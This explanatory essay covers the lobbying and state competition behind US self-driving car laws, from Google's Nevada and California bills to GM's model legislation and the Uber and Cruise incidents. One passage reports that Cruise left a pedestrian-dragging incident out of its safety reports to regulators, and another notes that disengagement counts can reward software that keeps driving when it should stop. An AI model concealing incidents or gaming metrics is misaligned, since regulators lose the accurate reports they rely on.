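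Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that had long criticized Google's data practices, wanted the law to let companies collect only the data they needed to run the car. The request was reasonable because a car that records its surroundings and its passengers' journeys could give an advertising company a lot of information. The legislature required only that manufacturers tell buyers in writing what the technology collects. The group's report on the hearing also described members' fears that the bill provided too little oversight of truly driverless cars.

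Governor Jerry Brown rode to Google's headquarters in a self-driving Prius on September 25, 2012, and signed the bill there.

### Who pays when a converted car crashes?

The carmakers objected mainly that Google's equipment would be bolted onto their cars. McGreevy (2012) reported in *Automakers put speed bump in front of bill on driverless cars* that their lobbyist, Gene Erbin, told a Senate committee, "Who's going to get sued? We are." An injured person can sue several companies at once and has good reason to include the richest. In many American courts, a manufacturer's liability for a product that someone else altered depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the alteration. A law that expressly allowed such alterations might make them easier to foresee.

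An August version of SB 1298 stated that the legislature did not intend the new law to make a conversion "reasonably foreseeable" to the original manufacturer, although a carmaker that helped with the conversion would remain liable. The final text omits that language, and trial lawyers had lobbied to keep the carmakers liable. After the signing, the carmakers complained that they had no protection even if somebody converted a car without their knowledge (Chea, 2012, *California governor signs driverless cars bill*).

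The carmakers had a good case. A company that neither installed nor approved a computer can do little to stop it from failing, so making that company pay would not make the computer safer. But it may be hard to tell after a crash whether the computer or the original brakes failed. A broad exemption could also leave a victim with nothing if a small conversion company went bankrupt. The trial lawyers' position protected such victims and also let the lawyers keep suing defendants with money.

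Nevada's DMV had refused the same request because it thought courts should decide product liability. The state's legislature overruled it in 2013. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A*, the original manufacturer is not liable for a defect caused by a third party's conversion unless the defect was already present in the car. Victims can therefore sue the carmaker over bad brakes, but not over software that someone else added. *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017) explains that in 2017 Nevada extended the immunity to developers of driving systems that others modify without permission. By then, companies such as Google had their own driving systems that others might tamper with.

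### Was self-driving already legal?

Google may not have needed permission. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar then at Stanford, reviewed international, federal and state law and found nothing that categorically prohibited automated driving. American law generally allows an activity unless a rule forbids it. In *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, Smith (2013) concluded that Nevada, Florida and California had mainly regulated self-driving cars rather than "legalized" them. Nevada required special registration of the car and its operator, while neighboring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, did not. SB 1298 supports this reading because it includes a finding that California "presently does not prohibit or specifically regulate" the cars.

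Smith's argument was strongest for cars with a human ready to intervene. New York required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it "at all times". Smith thought that even an empty car would probably satisfy the treaty if it drove as safely and lawfully as a person. A court might have disagreed, and no state could have overridden the treaty, because it is federal law.

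Google wanted state laws partly for legal certainty. Smith acknowledged that "definitely legal" sounds better than "probably legal" to an insurer or a business partner. The texting exemption and the rules for empty cars also settled real doubts. But Google had been testing in California for years without a statute, so certainty does not explain why it was in such a hurry.

Legitimacy explains the timing better. Smith later observed in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who’s at the Wheel?* that a state friendly to automated driving could decide that its laws already allowed it, while a hostile state would probably decide the opposite. Google could make states friendly by giving politicians rides before anything had gone wrong. Nevada's governor was enthusiastic after his ride, and Nevada's law then helped Padilla persuade his colleagues. Callander's theory of a race between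 learning and lobbying assumes that an industry gains power as it grows. Google had few self-driving cars and no customers for them, but it acted before anyone had seen the harm and while few opponents had organized.

The choice of regulator may have mattered too. Both states' bills initially gave the main role to another agency, the transportation department in Nevada and the Highway Patrol in California, but the final versions gave it to the DMV. The change suited Google well in Nevada, because the DMV's director already supported the project and his staff depended on the company's knowledge. California's DMV proved much harder to please. No direct evidence shows that Google asked for the change in either state.

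### The rules Google did not want

In May 2014, Google announced a small fleet of prototypes without steering wheels or pedals, but California's SB 1298 required test cars to have a driver who could take manual control. The state's testing regulations took effect that September. The DMV then missed its January 2015 deadline for rules on public use.

In April 2015 Google opposed SB 1167, a self-driving bill in Texas. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argued in *Google Now Opposes State Automated Vehicle Legislation?* that the company had learned from its mistake in California. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2015) shows that representatives of Google and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers registered against the bill without testifying. The list doesn't include their reasons, and Google declined to explain its position to reporters. The carmakers'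 spokesman, however, feared that Texas would create its own safety or manufacturing standards and slow the technology down, according to The Texas Tribune's *Self-Driving Car Bill Stalled by Google, Carmakers* (2015).

The text of the bill suggests a simpler reason for Google's opposition. The bill defined "operator" much as Nevada did, but it would have barred ordinary owners from operating the cars. Only people working for or designated by a state agency, an authorized manufacturer or an authorized "upfitter" could have done so, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2015). State police would also have set minimum requirements and limited where the cars could go. Texas had no law on self-driving cars, and Google had already driven one there in 2013, so it had little to gain from the bill, whatever had happened in California.

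The bill's sponsor, Senator Rodney Ellis, dropped it but predicted that the industry would return to ask for clear instructions. In May 2017 a witness from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, testified in favor of a different Texas bill, according to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2017). An entrant may therefore want a permissive law but prefer no law to a restrictive one.

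Google's larger setback came on December 16, 2015, eight months after the Texas hearing. The California DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015) proposed requiring a licensed driver with a special certificate in every autonomous car. The driver would have to monitor the car constantly and be responsible for its traffic violations. A third party would test each car's driving. Manufacturers would get three-year permits, could lease cars but not sell them, and would report on the cars' performance every month. The draft excluded cars that could run without a driver, leaving them for later rules.

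Google said it was "gravely disappointed" that California was "already writing a ceiling" on the technology (Fortune, 2015). Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, objected in a blog post that the draft rules excluded people who cannot drive (quoted in Fortune, 2016). This was a fair point, since a blind person could not travel alone in a car that needs a licensed driver. Google also believed that handing control back and forth between software and a human was dangerous, according to Robohub's *California’s new DMV regulations may kill the state’s robocar lead* (2015).

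The DMV had reason to be cautious about a product that no company had yet offered to the public. But it wanted manufacturers to gain more experience testing driverless vehicles on public roads. They could not do so in California because SB 1298, the law Google had promoted, allowed testing only with a driver in the seat.

The draft also went further on privacy than the legislature had. Manufacturers would need written approval from the car's operator to collect data not necessary for safe driving, which was close to what Consumer Watchdog had requested in 2012.

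These rules never took effect in this form. The DMV held workshops in early 2016 and published a new proposal in March 2017. California later permitted driverless service.

### What Google gained and lost

Google gained public endorsement from two governors and legal status as a manufacturer without owning a factory. It also helped write Nevada's regulations, parts of which California then copied. If it had hoped to keep competitors out, it failed, since eleven manufacturers held California testing permits by December 2015.

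Google mainly lost the freedom to act without permission. Before SB 1298, a company could argue that California allowed its cars because nothing prohibited them. Once the regulations took effect, companies needed the DMV's approval to put the cars into public use. The Competitive Enterprise Institute had correctly warned of this in 2012, but its account leaves out what might have happened without the law. Legislators reacting to a serious crash could have written a stricter law that didn't require the DMV to approve cars it found safe. Google's early caution also benefited the public, since it brought insurance requirements and crash recorders before the cars became common.

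Nevada has since rewritten much of its first law, mostly in the industry's favor.

| Subject | Nevada's first rules (2011–12) | Nevada statute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle | Uses artificial intelligence, sensors and GPS to drive itself | Has a driving system at SAE Level 3, 4 or 5 |
| Human role | The person who engages the system is the driver, even if absent | A Level 4 or 5 car needs no human driver, and the system counts as performing the driver's physical acts |
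| DMV's power | Must set minimum safety standards | May write regulations but may not add requirements for operation or testing |
| Security for testing | $1 million to $3 million | $5 million |
| Carmaker's liability for others' conversions | Left to the courts | None, unless the defect was there originally |

The legislature amended the 2011 definition of an autonomous vehicle in 2013 and again in 2017, when it adopted the SAE levels. It kept the idea that a car could legally drive with nobody inside, and it kept the DMV as regulator. In 2017 it also barred local governments from taxing the cars or imposing their own requirements.

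## What happened when carmakers promoted their own bill?

Four years after Google won its California law over the carmakers' objections, General Motors (GM) and other carmakers wrote their own self-driving bill. According to *Michigan Just Passed the Most Permissive Self-Driving Car Laws in the Country* (Korosec, 2016), they presented it to Michigan's transportation department and to State Senator Mike Kowall, who introduced it.

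Michigan was a natural place to start. GM, Ford and Fiat Chrysler had headquarters there, and GM had 53,000 employees in the state, according to the Senate Fiscal Agency's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017). Since 2013, Michigan had banned automated driving except for research and testing, and supporters of the bill feared losing the industry to states with newer laws, such as California and Nevada.

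Governor Rick Snyder signed a package of four bills in December 2016. SB 995 made automated driving legal in general and let companies test cars with nobody inside. SB 996, the Safe Automated Vehicle (SAVE) Act, covered fleets of self-driving taxis open to the public, the business that GM, Google and Uber all wanted.

### What the SAVE Act required

The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 996* (2016) calls such a fleet a "SAVE project". Almost every condition for running one suited established carmakers, though most also had some public benefit.

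| Condition | Advantage for an established carmaker | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Only a motor vehicle manufacturer may take part | Keeps out software and ride-hailing companies | Federal regulators already know the company |
| The manufacturer owns or controls every car | A ride-hailing company cannot run the fleet by itself | One company is responsible for the cars |
| Every car has automatic crash notification | GM already sold such a service, OnStar | The car can summon help when it has no driver |
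| Every car records data before a crash | The manufacturer chooses how many seconds to record | Investigators get evidence, though perhaps not much |
| The manufacturer certifies itself and chooses where to operate | It can start as soon as it notifies the state | Service may begin sooner |
| The manufacturer insures the cars and accepts liability when the system is at fault | A large company can afford this more easily | Victims know whom to pursue |

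The definition of a manufacturer mattered most. The version of the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 995* (2016) that the Senate passed in September defined a manufacturer as a company that had "manufactured and distributed" federally certified vehicles in the United States and registered with NHTSA. GM easily met this definition. Google had much more experience with automated driving but did not sell cars.

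Although the SAVE Act restricted competition, it did not require carmakers to provide evidence that their software could drive. According to the Senate Fiscal Agency, the state did not have to approve a carmaker's certification or monitor its fleet. A carmaker that had never tested a self-driving car on a public road could therefore start a driverless taxi service by notifying the state and certifying that the cars could obey traffic law. Opponents wanted a professional driver in every car, ready to take over.

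### How other companies got in

Under the original bills, only manufacturers could take part in any "on-demand automated motor vehicle network". Before their vote, senators loosened this by also allowing fleets whose cars a manufacturer "supplied or controlled". In Stanford CIS's *Michigan's Automated Driving Bills* (2016), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith thought the revised text might let any company run driverless taxis, or might force technology companies to partner with a carmaker.

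On September 13, John Krafcik, who led Google's self-driving car project, asked a House committee to change the definition of a manufacturer because some people might read "distributed" to exclude a company that sold no cars, according to Auto Service World's *Google Seeks Amendment To Michigan Driverless Car Bills*. The House then added a second way to qualify. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 995* (2016), a company had to have made automated vehicles in the United States that were certified to federal standards, driven at least one million miles on American public roads with a test driver and the automated system engaged, and obtained $10 million of insurance, a bond or proof that it could insure itself.

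When Google's project became Waymo in December 2016, it was probably the only technology company that could meet these terms. It had driven more than 2.5 million miles by early 2017, according to Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars*, and its parent company could easily provide $10 million. It was unclear whether Waymo had "manufactured" anything, since it was fitting its system to Chrysler minivans. The law firm Miller Canfield thought, in *Michigan's New Automated Vehicle Legislation*, that a company that converted cars and then certified them might qualify. If not, Waymo could still run a network with cars that Chrysler supplied.

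Uber probably fell far short on mileage. It put 16 self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco that December. If each had driven 200 miles a day, the fleet would have needed more than ten months to reach a million miles. But Uber could argue that Volvo supplied its cars. Tesla made and sold its own cars, so it would qualify unless a court took "distributed" to mean distributed through dealers. A startup that converted used cars had the weakest claim.

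Even a company that failed every test might have been able to operate, because SB 995 also allowed automated vehicles on Michigan's roads and did not expressly ban other taxi services. Miller Canfield concluded that such a service was arguably legal but would lack the main benefit of an approved network, protection from local fees and regulation until the end of 2022. The firm also noticed that a carmaker could avoid the reporting duties by running an approved network without calling it a SAVE project. Smith told Fortune that the final laws were "still a mess".

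Steudle, the state's transportation director, believed Google and Uber were satisfied that they could now qualify. Uber welcomed the changes in SB 995 but opposed the SAVE Act's "anti-tech protectionist elements" and did not want other states to copy the laws. The compromise served Waymo particularly well because it removed most of the obstacle to Waymo's own service and left a million-mile requirement for technology companies that came later.

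### GM takes the bill to other states

GM treated the SAVE Act as a model bill. GM lobbyist Harry Lightsey knew of at least ten states where the language was circulating. Lowy's (2017) Associated Press investigation, *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*, found that legislators in four states said GM lobbyists had asked them to sponsor such bills. Lightsey denied this and said the sponsors were acting on their own. His denial is hard to believe, because Representative Michael Zalewski of Illinois also told Fox Business that GM had approached him, mentioning its success in Michigan and describing Chicago as a big market.

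GM had given a total of $13,000 to three sponsors in Illinois and two in Tennessee, in amounts between $2,000 and $3,500. William Lamberth, the sponsor in the Tennessee House, received a $2,000 donation one month before he introduced his bill. He and Zalewski denied any connection between the donations and the bills, and the sums are too small to show that GM bought anybody's support. Jobs may have mattered more. State Senator William Ferguson of Maryland introduced a bill partly because he hoped that GM would expand a transmission plant near Baltimore. He said GM's lobbyists had told him that the company would look more favorably on expanding in a state with a suitable law, but later clarified that they had made no explicit promise. GM also had dealerships throughout the country, many with close ties to local politicians.

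Other legislators refused. Representative Faith Winter of Colorado did not want to "pick winners and losers". In Arizona, the governor's staff and several legislators met GM, Waymo, Uber, Lyft and other companies in January 2017 to discuss GM's proposal. Senator Bob Worsley, the Republican chairman of the state Senate's transportation committee, said every company except GM opposed the proposal, which he called protectionist.

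The Associated Press reported that the new bills lacked Michigan's compromise language. Fox Business found an exception in Zalewski's bill, which let a company with a million test miles count as a manufacturer. In *The SAVe Act* (2017), the lawyers Lange, Licht, Khanduja and Desmond listed a seventh state, Oregon. Oregon's bill defined manufacturers more broadly but still limited which of them could operate.

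| State | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | SB 996, with SB 995 | Became law in December 2016, with ways in for other companies |
| Georgia | HB 248, then SB 219 | SB 219 became law in May 2017 without the limit to manufacturers |
| Tennessee | HB 381, with SB 151 | SB 151 became law in June 2017 without the limit |
| Illinois | HB 2747 | Did not pass |
| Maryland | SB 902 | Did not pass |
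| Massachusetts | SD 1470 | Did not pass |
| Oregon | HB 3119 | Did not pass |

Georgia's legislators had studied the subject in 2014 and concluded that a bad bill would be worse than none. According to Hicks and Ponce (2018), in *SB 219*, Google and Uber objected when a large carmaker proposed a Michigan-style bill, and legislators decided to negotiate a text with all sides. HB 248 still reserved its special framework for manufacturers' fleets. Smith (2017), in *Legislative Shout Outs to Georgia and Virginia*, nevertheless praised its careful treatment of existing law and thought it need not shut out other developers, but expected Maryland's bill to be clearly restrictive. A Senate committee then cut SB 219 from 22 sections to four, removing geographical limits, advance authorization and data collection. The final law covers carmakers, technology companies that convert cars, taxi companies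 and individual owners. After legislators rejected the narrower bill, the carmakers joined the coalition behind the new one.

In Tennessee, Senator Mark Green, one of the sponsors, said the disputed wording was there "to get people to join the discussion", and it was removed during that discussion. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 151* (2017) lets any company operate a driverless car that is registered, certified to federal standards when built, capable of obeying traffic law, and able to reach a reasonably safe state if its system fails. The law also required $5 million of insurance until July 2021. The Mercatus Center's *Tennessee Needs to Clear Path for Driverless Cars* criticized the law for excluding Uber and Waymo, but the enacted text contains no such exclusion.

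Illinois did pass a law on automated vehicles in 2017, but it only stopped cities from banning them.

### Was there a safety case for the bill?

GM argued that one company's bad accident could turn the public against all self-driving cars. Lightsey said the bills ensured that participants had the background and ability to protect the public (Yvkoff, 2017, *GM Backing Bills That Could Block Uber, Waymo from Testing Self-Driving Cars*). This is a serious argument, because a careless company bears only part of the harm when people lose trust in an entire technology, and so has too little reason to be careful. Carmakers also knew how to test brakes and airbags, run recalls and deal with federal regulators.

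Uber soon became an example of what GM feared. In December 2016 it refused to get a $150 California permit for its self-driving cars in San Francisco, and one of them ran a red light. Uber blamed human error, but sources told the New York Times that the car had been driving itself (quoted in Miller 2017, *Vaporware lobbies up*). Miller thought public safety and proper testing were big issues but still opposed a law that favored one company. A reader commented on the post that GM's own faulty ignition switches had led to 124 deaths.

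Lange and colleagues, who worked in the antitrust practice of the law firm WilmerHale, called the safety argument a pretext. States could already revoke a dangerous car's registration, and NHTSA could order a recall. In 2016, technology companies drove hundreds of thousands more autonomous miles in California than carmakers did, and their test drivers took over less often. The takeover rates are weak evidence, because companies tested on different roads and may have told their drivers to intervene at different points. The mileage is stronger evidence that building cars and building self-driving software require different experience. NHTSA made a similar point later in 2017.

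The lawyers also thought that the crash-notification requirement seemed tailored to services like OnStar. Michigan's definition, at least, is broad enough to cover any service that combines wireless communication with the car's location to help decide whether to send medical help, or to send it. GM had a head start, but competitors could build or buy an equivalent. The lawyers also warned that some versions, such as SB 995, protected only carmakers from liability when somebody else modified a vehicle without permission. That complaint does not fit the final Michigan law, because the enacted SB 995 gives the same immunity to companies that make automated driving systems.

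WilmerHale may have had a client with a stake in the dispute. The article doesn't name one, and its disclaimer says only that the opinions do not necessarily reflect those of the firm or its clients. Readers can still check most of the argument against the bills.

GM's case fails mainly because the bill's reasoning was inconsistent. If a million test miles showed that a company was safe, carmakers should have needed them too; otherwise, there was no reason to demand them from Waymo. Georgia and Tennessee required insurance and federal certification regardless of what else a company manufactured. Their laws were fairer to competitors than GM's bill, but not much stricter about safety, because neither state required independent proof that the software drove well.

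### Why the carmakers split

GM fits the prediction that incumbents seek definitions that suit what they own, but carmakers as a group do not. In Michigan, Toyota and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers supported SB 995 but stayed neutral on the SAVE Act, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Autonomous and Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016). Ford and Lyft supported both. A few months later, the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, whose members included Ford, Lyft, Volvo, Uber and Waymo, opposed GM's bills in other states. Lyft belonged to the coalition even though GM was one of its investors.

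Some carmakers had business reasons to break with GM. Volvo's cars carried Uber's system, and Fiat Chrysler was building minivans for Waymo. These carmakers would have lost customers under a law that shut out technology companies. Audi and its parent, Volkswagen, had a different problem. Audi planned to sell a partly self-driving car in 2018 that still needed a driver ready to step in, and it feared that bills written for fully driverless fleets could exclude the car. Audi's government affairs director complained that GM had been unwilling to change the text, although GM told Fox Business in February 2017 that it was discussing the wording with Uber and Waymo.

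Ford's change of position is harder to explain, because Ford would have qualified in every state. It did not expect to have a driverless car in commercial use until 2021. Smith inferred from the Michigan bills that at least one major carmaker was close to launching a driverless taxi service. Ford may have worried that a law reserved for carmakers would mostly help the first carmaker ready to use it.

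Salop and Scheffman's formula shows how much a company can gain from a rule that raises its rivals' costs, but the company first has to get the rule passed. The bill's definition of "manufacturer" made it obvious whom it would exclude, and GM's rivals included some of the richest companies in the country, which could hire lobbyists and offer legislators an alternative text. The advantage would also have lasted only as long as GM had a taxi business to protect, and GM later closed Cruise, the subsidiary building one.

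The million-mile requirement was less conspicuous, and it survived in Michigan. If testing costs $5 a mile, a startup would have to spend $5 million to qualify as a manufacturer, while a carmaker would not have to drive any test miles. Waymo had already driven that far and had little reason to object. The companies that would bear most of the cost were small or did not exist yet, so, as Olson's theory predicts, they had no lobbyists to oppose the requirement.

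## Did competition between states weaken self-driving safety rules?

Companies that dislike a state's rules can lobby to change them, as Google and GM did, or move their cars to another state. In December 2016 Uber moved its self-driving cars from California to Arizona after a dispute over a permit, and in March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. If Arizona kept its rules loose to attract companies and other states had to follow, competition made the roads less safe. There are theoretical reasons to expect that outcome, but also reasons to expect the opposite.

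### Three theories of regulatory races

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that competition between local governments can serve residents well. People choose where to live partly by comparing taxes and services, so one town can offer good schools and high taxes while another offers weaker schools and low taxes. By the same logic, a state whose residents want self-driving cars early could accept more risk than a state whose residents would rather wait. The argument assumes that people can move easily, know what they are choosing, and bear the consequences of their own government's decisions.

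A race to the bottom is competition that leaves every government with looser rules than it wants. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis complained that states competing to charter companies had run a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Suppose a company will spend $50 million a year on testing, split evenly between two states unless one has looser rules and gets it all. Strict rules prevent all crashes, while loose rules allow crashes that cost $10 million a year in total, paid by the states where the testing happens. If both states stay strict, each gains $25 million. A state that loosens its rules alone gains $40 million and leaves the other with nothing. The other then loosens its rules too, and each ends up with $20 million after paying half the crash costs. Neither state would loosen its rules first if the crashes cost more than $25 million a year.

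In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how competition can tighten rules, which he called the "California effect". Congress let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country and let other states copy them. Carmakers could not afford to lose California's buyers, and building one clean car was often cheaper than building two versions. Once they had paid to comply, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. The effect should be weaker for testing rules, because a car keeps its exhaust equipment when it leaves California, but a California testing permit does not apply in Phoenix.

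The theories differ most in what they predict other states will do after one state loosens its rules. In a race to the bottom, rival states loosen theirs too and hesitate to tighten them even after an accident. If Tiebout is right, states keep different rules that match what their residents want. If Vogel is right, companies follow California's rules even in states that don't require it, or other states adopt those rules. One company moving to another state fits the first two theories equally well. Even if states generally loosened their rules, that might not be a race to the bottom, since the old rules may have been pointless.

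### Arizona competes for Uber

Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order in August 2015 that required Arizona's agencies to support testing of self-driving cars on public roads. According to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a licensed employee or contractor had to monitor each vehicle but did not have to be inside it. The order repealed no safety rules for self-driving cars, because Arizona had none. Its main effect was probably to assure companies that they were welcome in the state.

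Uber arrived in Arizona 16 months later. It had refused to get a California permit because, as Fortune reported, it thought a car with a safety driver did not meet the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber put its fleet on trucks bound for Arizona (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*).

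Arizona openly competed for self-driving car testing. The Associated Press' *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (2016) quotes Governor Doug Ducey calling California's rules "over-regulation" and saying, "California may not want you, but we do." In its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised that the state required "no special permits or licensing" and said it hoped more companies would come.

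But California was not driving the industry away. By January 2019 it had approved 62 permits for testing with a driver. The $150 fee cannot have mattered to Uber, but it may have minded having to report its crashes and how often its system disengaged, which a permit also required.

Ducey issued a second order on March 1, 2018, to advance Arizona's position as "a national leader", according to Yuma News Now. The order required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met federal standards, could reach a reasonably safe state if the system failed, and were registered and insured. The state had no process for checking these statements. Uber never filed anything because companies with a person in the car did not have to.

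### Who failed in Tempe?

On March 18, 2018, seventeen days after the second order, a self-driving test vehicle struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at about 10 p.m. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

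Uber's car was traveling at 45 mph when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that its braking could not prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when that would only lessen the impact, and to rely on the operator instead. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

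Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing them, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely checked whether operators followed the rules. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against inattention as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight". Uber therefore bears much more responsibility than the state, though the board does not assign legal blame.

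Arizona failed to ask Uber how it would keep operators attentive. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application covering this risk and have experts review it. Such a review might have prevented the crash. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article co-written by Bryant Walker Smith, who consults for the State of California, also argues that regulators might have prevented it by asking more questions. But Uber already had a written policy on phones, and a regulator could have approved a good plan that the company then ignored. California's requirement that companies train their operators would not have helped much, since the NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors. A simpler rule, such as Nevada's early requirement of two people in each test car, might have helped more.

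Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change the rules. In November 2019 the NTSB noted that any other developer could still test in Arizona as Uber had. A 2021 law codified much of the 2018 order, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

### Did other states follow Arizona?

Pennsylvania tightened its approach. It had no testing guidance when Uber drove in Pittsburgh before the crash, but it published some in July 2018. State officials told the NTSB that Uber's conduct in Tempe had significantly influenced the guidance. A company that wanted a permit to test above 25 mph had to put a second operator in the front or give a single operator enhanced training. Permits were voluntary, yet all six companies testing in the state applied, and the state sent every application back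 for more information or clarification. Officials thought companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. Uber resumed testing there in December 2018, at up to 25 mph and with two operators, which was more cautious than the state required.

California's record is more mixed. Waymo began driving without a safety driver in Arizona in November 2017, and California started to allow such tests in April 2018. Competition may have sped up California's decision, but SB 1298 had already required the state's DMV to write rules for public use, and the department kept requiring permits. Something similar happened with trucks. By October 2026, driverless semi-trucks were using Texas roads, some with no backup driver, according to *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026). California had opened its roads to autonomous trucks earlier that year.

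Texas, by contrast, tightened its rules. Its 2017 law let companies run driverless cars without a state permit and barred cities from adding their own rules. In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies to get state authorization before operating automated vehicles commercially. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (2026), the state began enforcing the law on May 28, 2026, and opened a public complaint process. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders. Before enforcement began, a Waymo car tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way in March, and another drove into floodwater in April, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

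The Texas requirements are modest. Among other conditions, each car must have a recording device, use a driving system that complies with federal law, obey traffic law, and be able to stop safely after a failure, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). The Dallas Express reports that companies certify their own compliance. But registration has already given the public new information. On the first day of enforcement, Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that Tesla had registered 42 robotaxis in the state and Waymo 577. Tesla had not given an official count in almost a year of service.

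| State | What a company must do before selling driverless rides | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Give police a plan for dealing with the cars, and state in writing that they meet the legal requirements | May suspend the registration of a car that is mechanically unsafe and a danger to others |
| Texas | Get authorization by certifying its own compliance, and give first responders a plan | Takes complaints and investigates serious incidents |
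| California | Get DMV permits for driverless testing and then public use, and a separate permit to charge fares | Reviews the company's record before approval, and may restrict, suspend or revoke permits |

Rules varied just as widely across the rest of the country. In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues sorted state self-driving laws passed between 2010 and 2023 into six subjects: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operators, testing, and the privacy of vehicle data. Only California had laws on all six, and ten states had none. Eighteen states had authorized testing, and five had addressed privacy. Northeastern states were generally cautious and Southern states permissive.

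Their table lists the subjects each state legislated on but doesn't measure how strict the laws were. Florida, Michigan and Nevada each covered five subjects, although all three welcomed the industry. Arizona and Texas each covered three, the same number as Massachusetts. Mallinson and colleagues also note that legislators who promote a new policy often point to rival states, especially neighbors. They add that companies can settle in a favorable state and then press other states to match it, a description that fits Uber and Arizona well.

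Competition encouraged Arizona to keep its rules loose, but it does not seem to have weakened the rules in other states. Pennsylvania and Texas added requirements after companies had arrived, which a race to the bottom should have discouraged. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because neither state's requirements were strict enough to make a company leave, and both states might have acted sooner without Arizona's example.

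Lasting differences between states fit Tiebout's theory better, but its assumptions hold poorly in this case. Pedestrians in Tempe had little say in Uber's tests and probably knew little about them, and a successful robotaxi would have benefited riders and shareholders across the country. In Texas, the ban on local rules also prevented Austin from choosing a different balance from Houston's.

### Permits in California

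California's permits gave the state a way to remove a dangerous company from the road, though they did not keep it off in the first place. Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, obtained all three kinds of DMV permit: testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. After a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV made the company halve its fleet.

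That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her beneath it. Cruise told regulators and the public about the first collisions but left out the dragging. When the DMV learned about the dragging, it suspended Cruise's permits because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permit to charge fares, and Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal fine.

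A permit system like this depends on honest reports. Companies with a testing permit had to tell the DMV about their crashes and miles, but before California revised its rules in 2026, those with a permit for public use did not have to. Reports can also create bad incentives. California's testers had to count how often their systems disengaged, and critics cited by the NTSB pointed out that a company could improve its score by letting the software keep driving when it should disengage.

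Cruise stopped its robotaxi service nationwide after the suspension, although California had no power over its cars in other states. Waymo did something similar in November 2026. The DMV barred it from California's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Nobody was hurt in the construction area. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

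The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other freeway markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), which were Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

This is a version of the California effect, though cost savings don't explain it. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a flaw that appears on a freeway near San Francisco probably exists in Phoenix as well. A crash on an Arizona freeway would also have been very hard to defend in court after a regulator called the cars a hazard. Waymo said only that it wanted to evaluate its performance. California changed what the company did in three other states but not their laws, and Waymo can resume there whenever it likes.

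### Are the cars safer under stricter rules?

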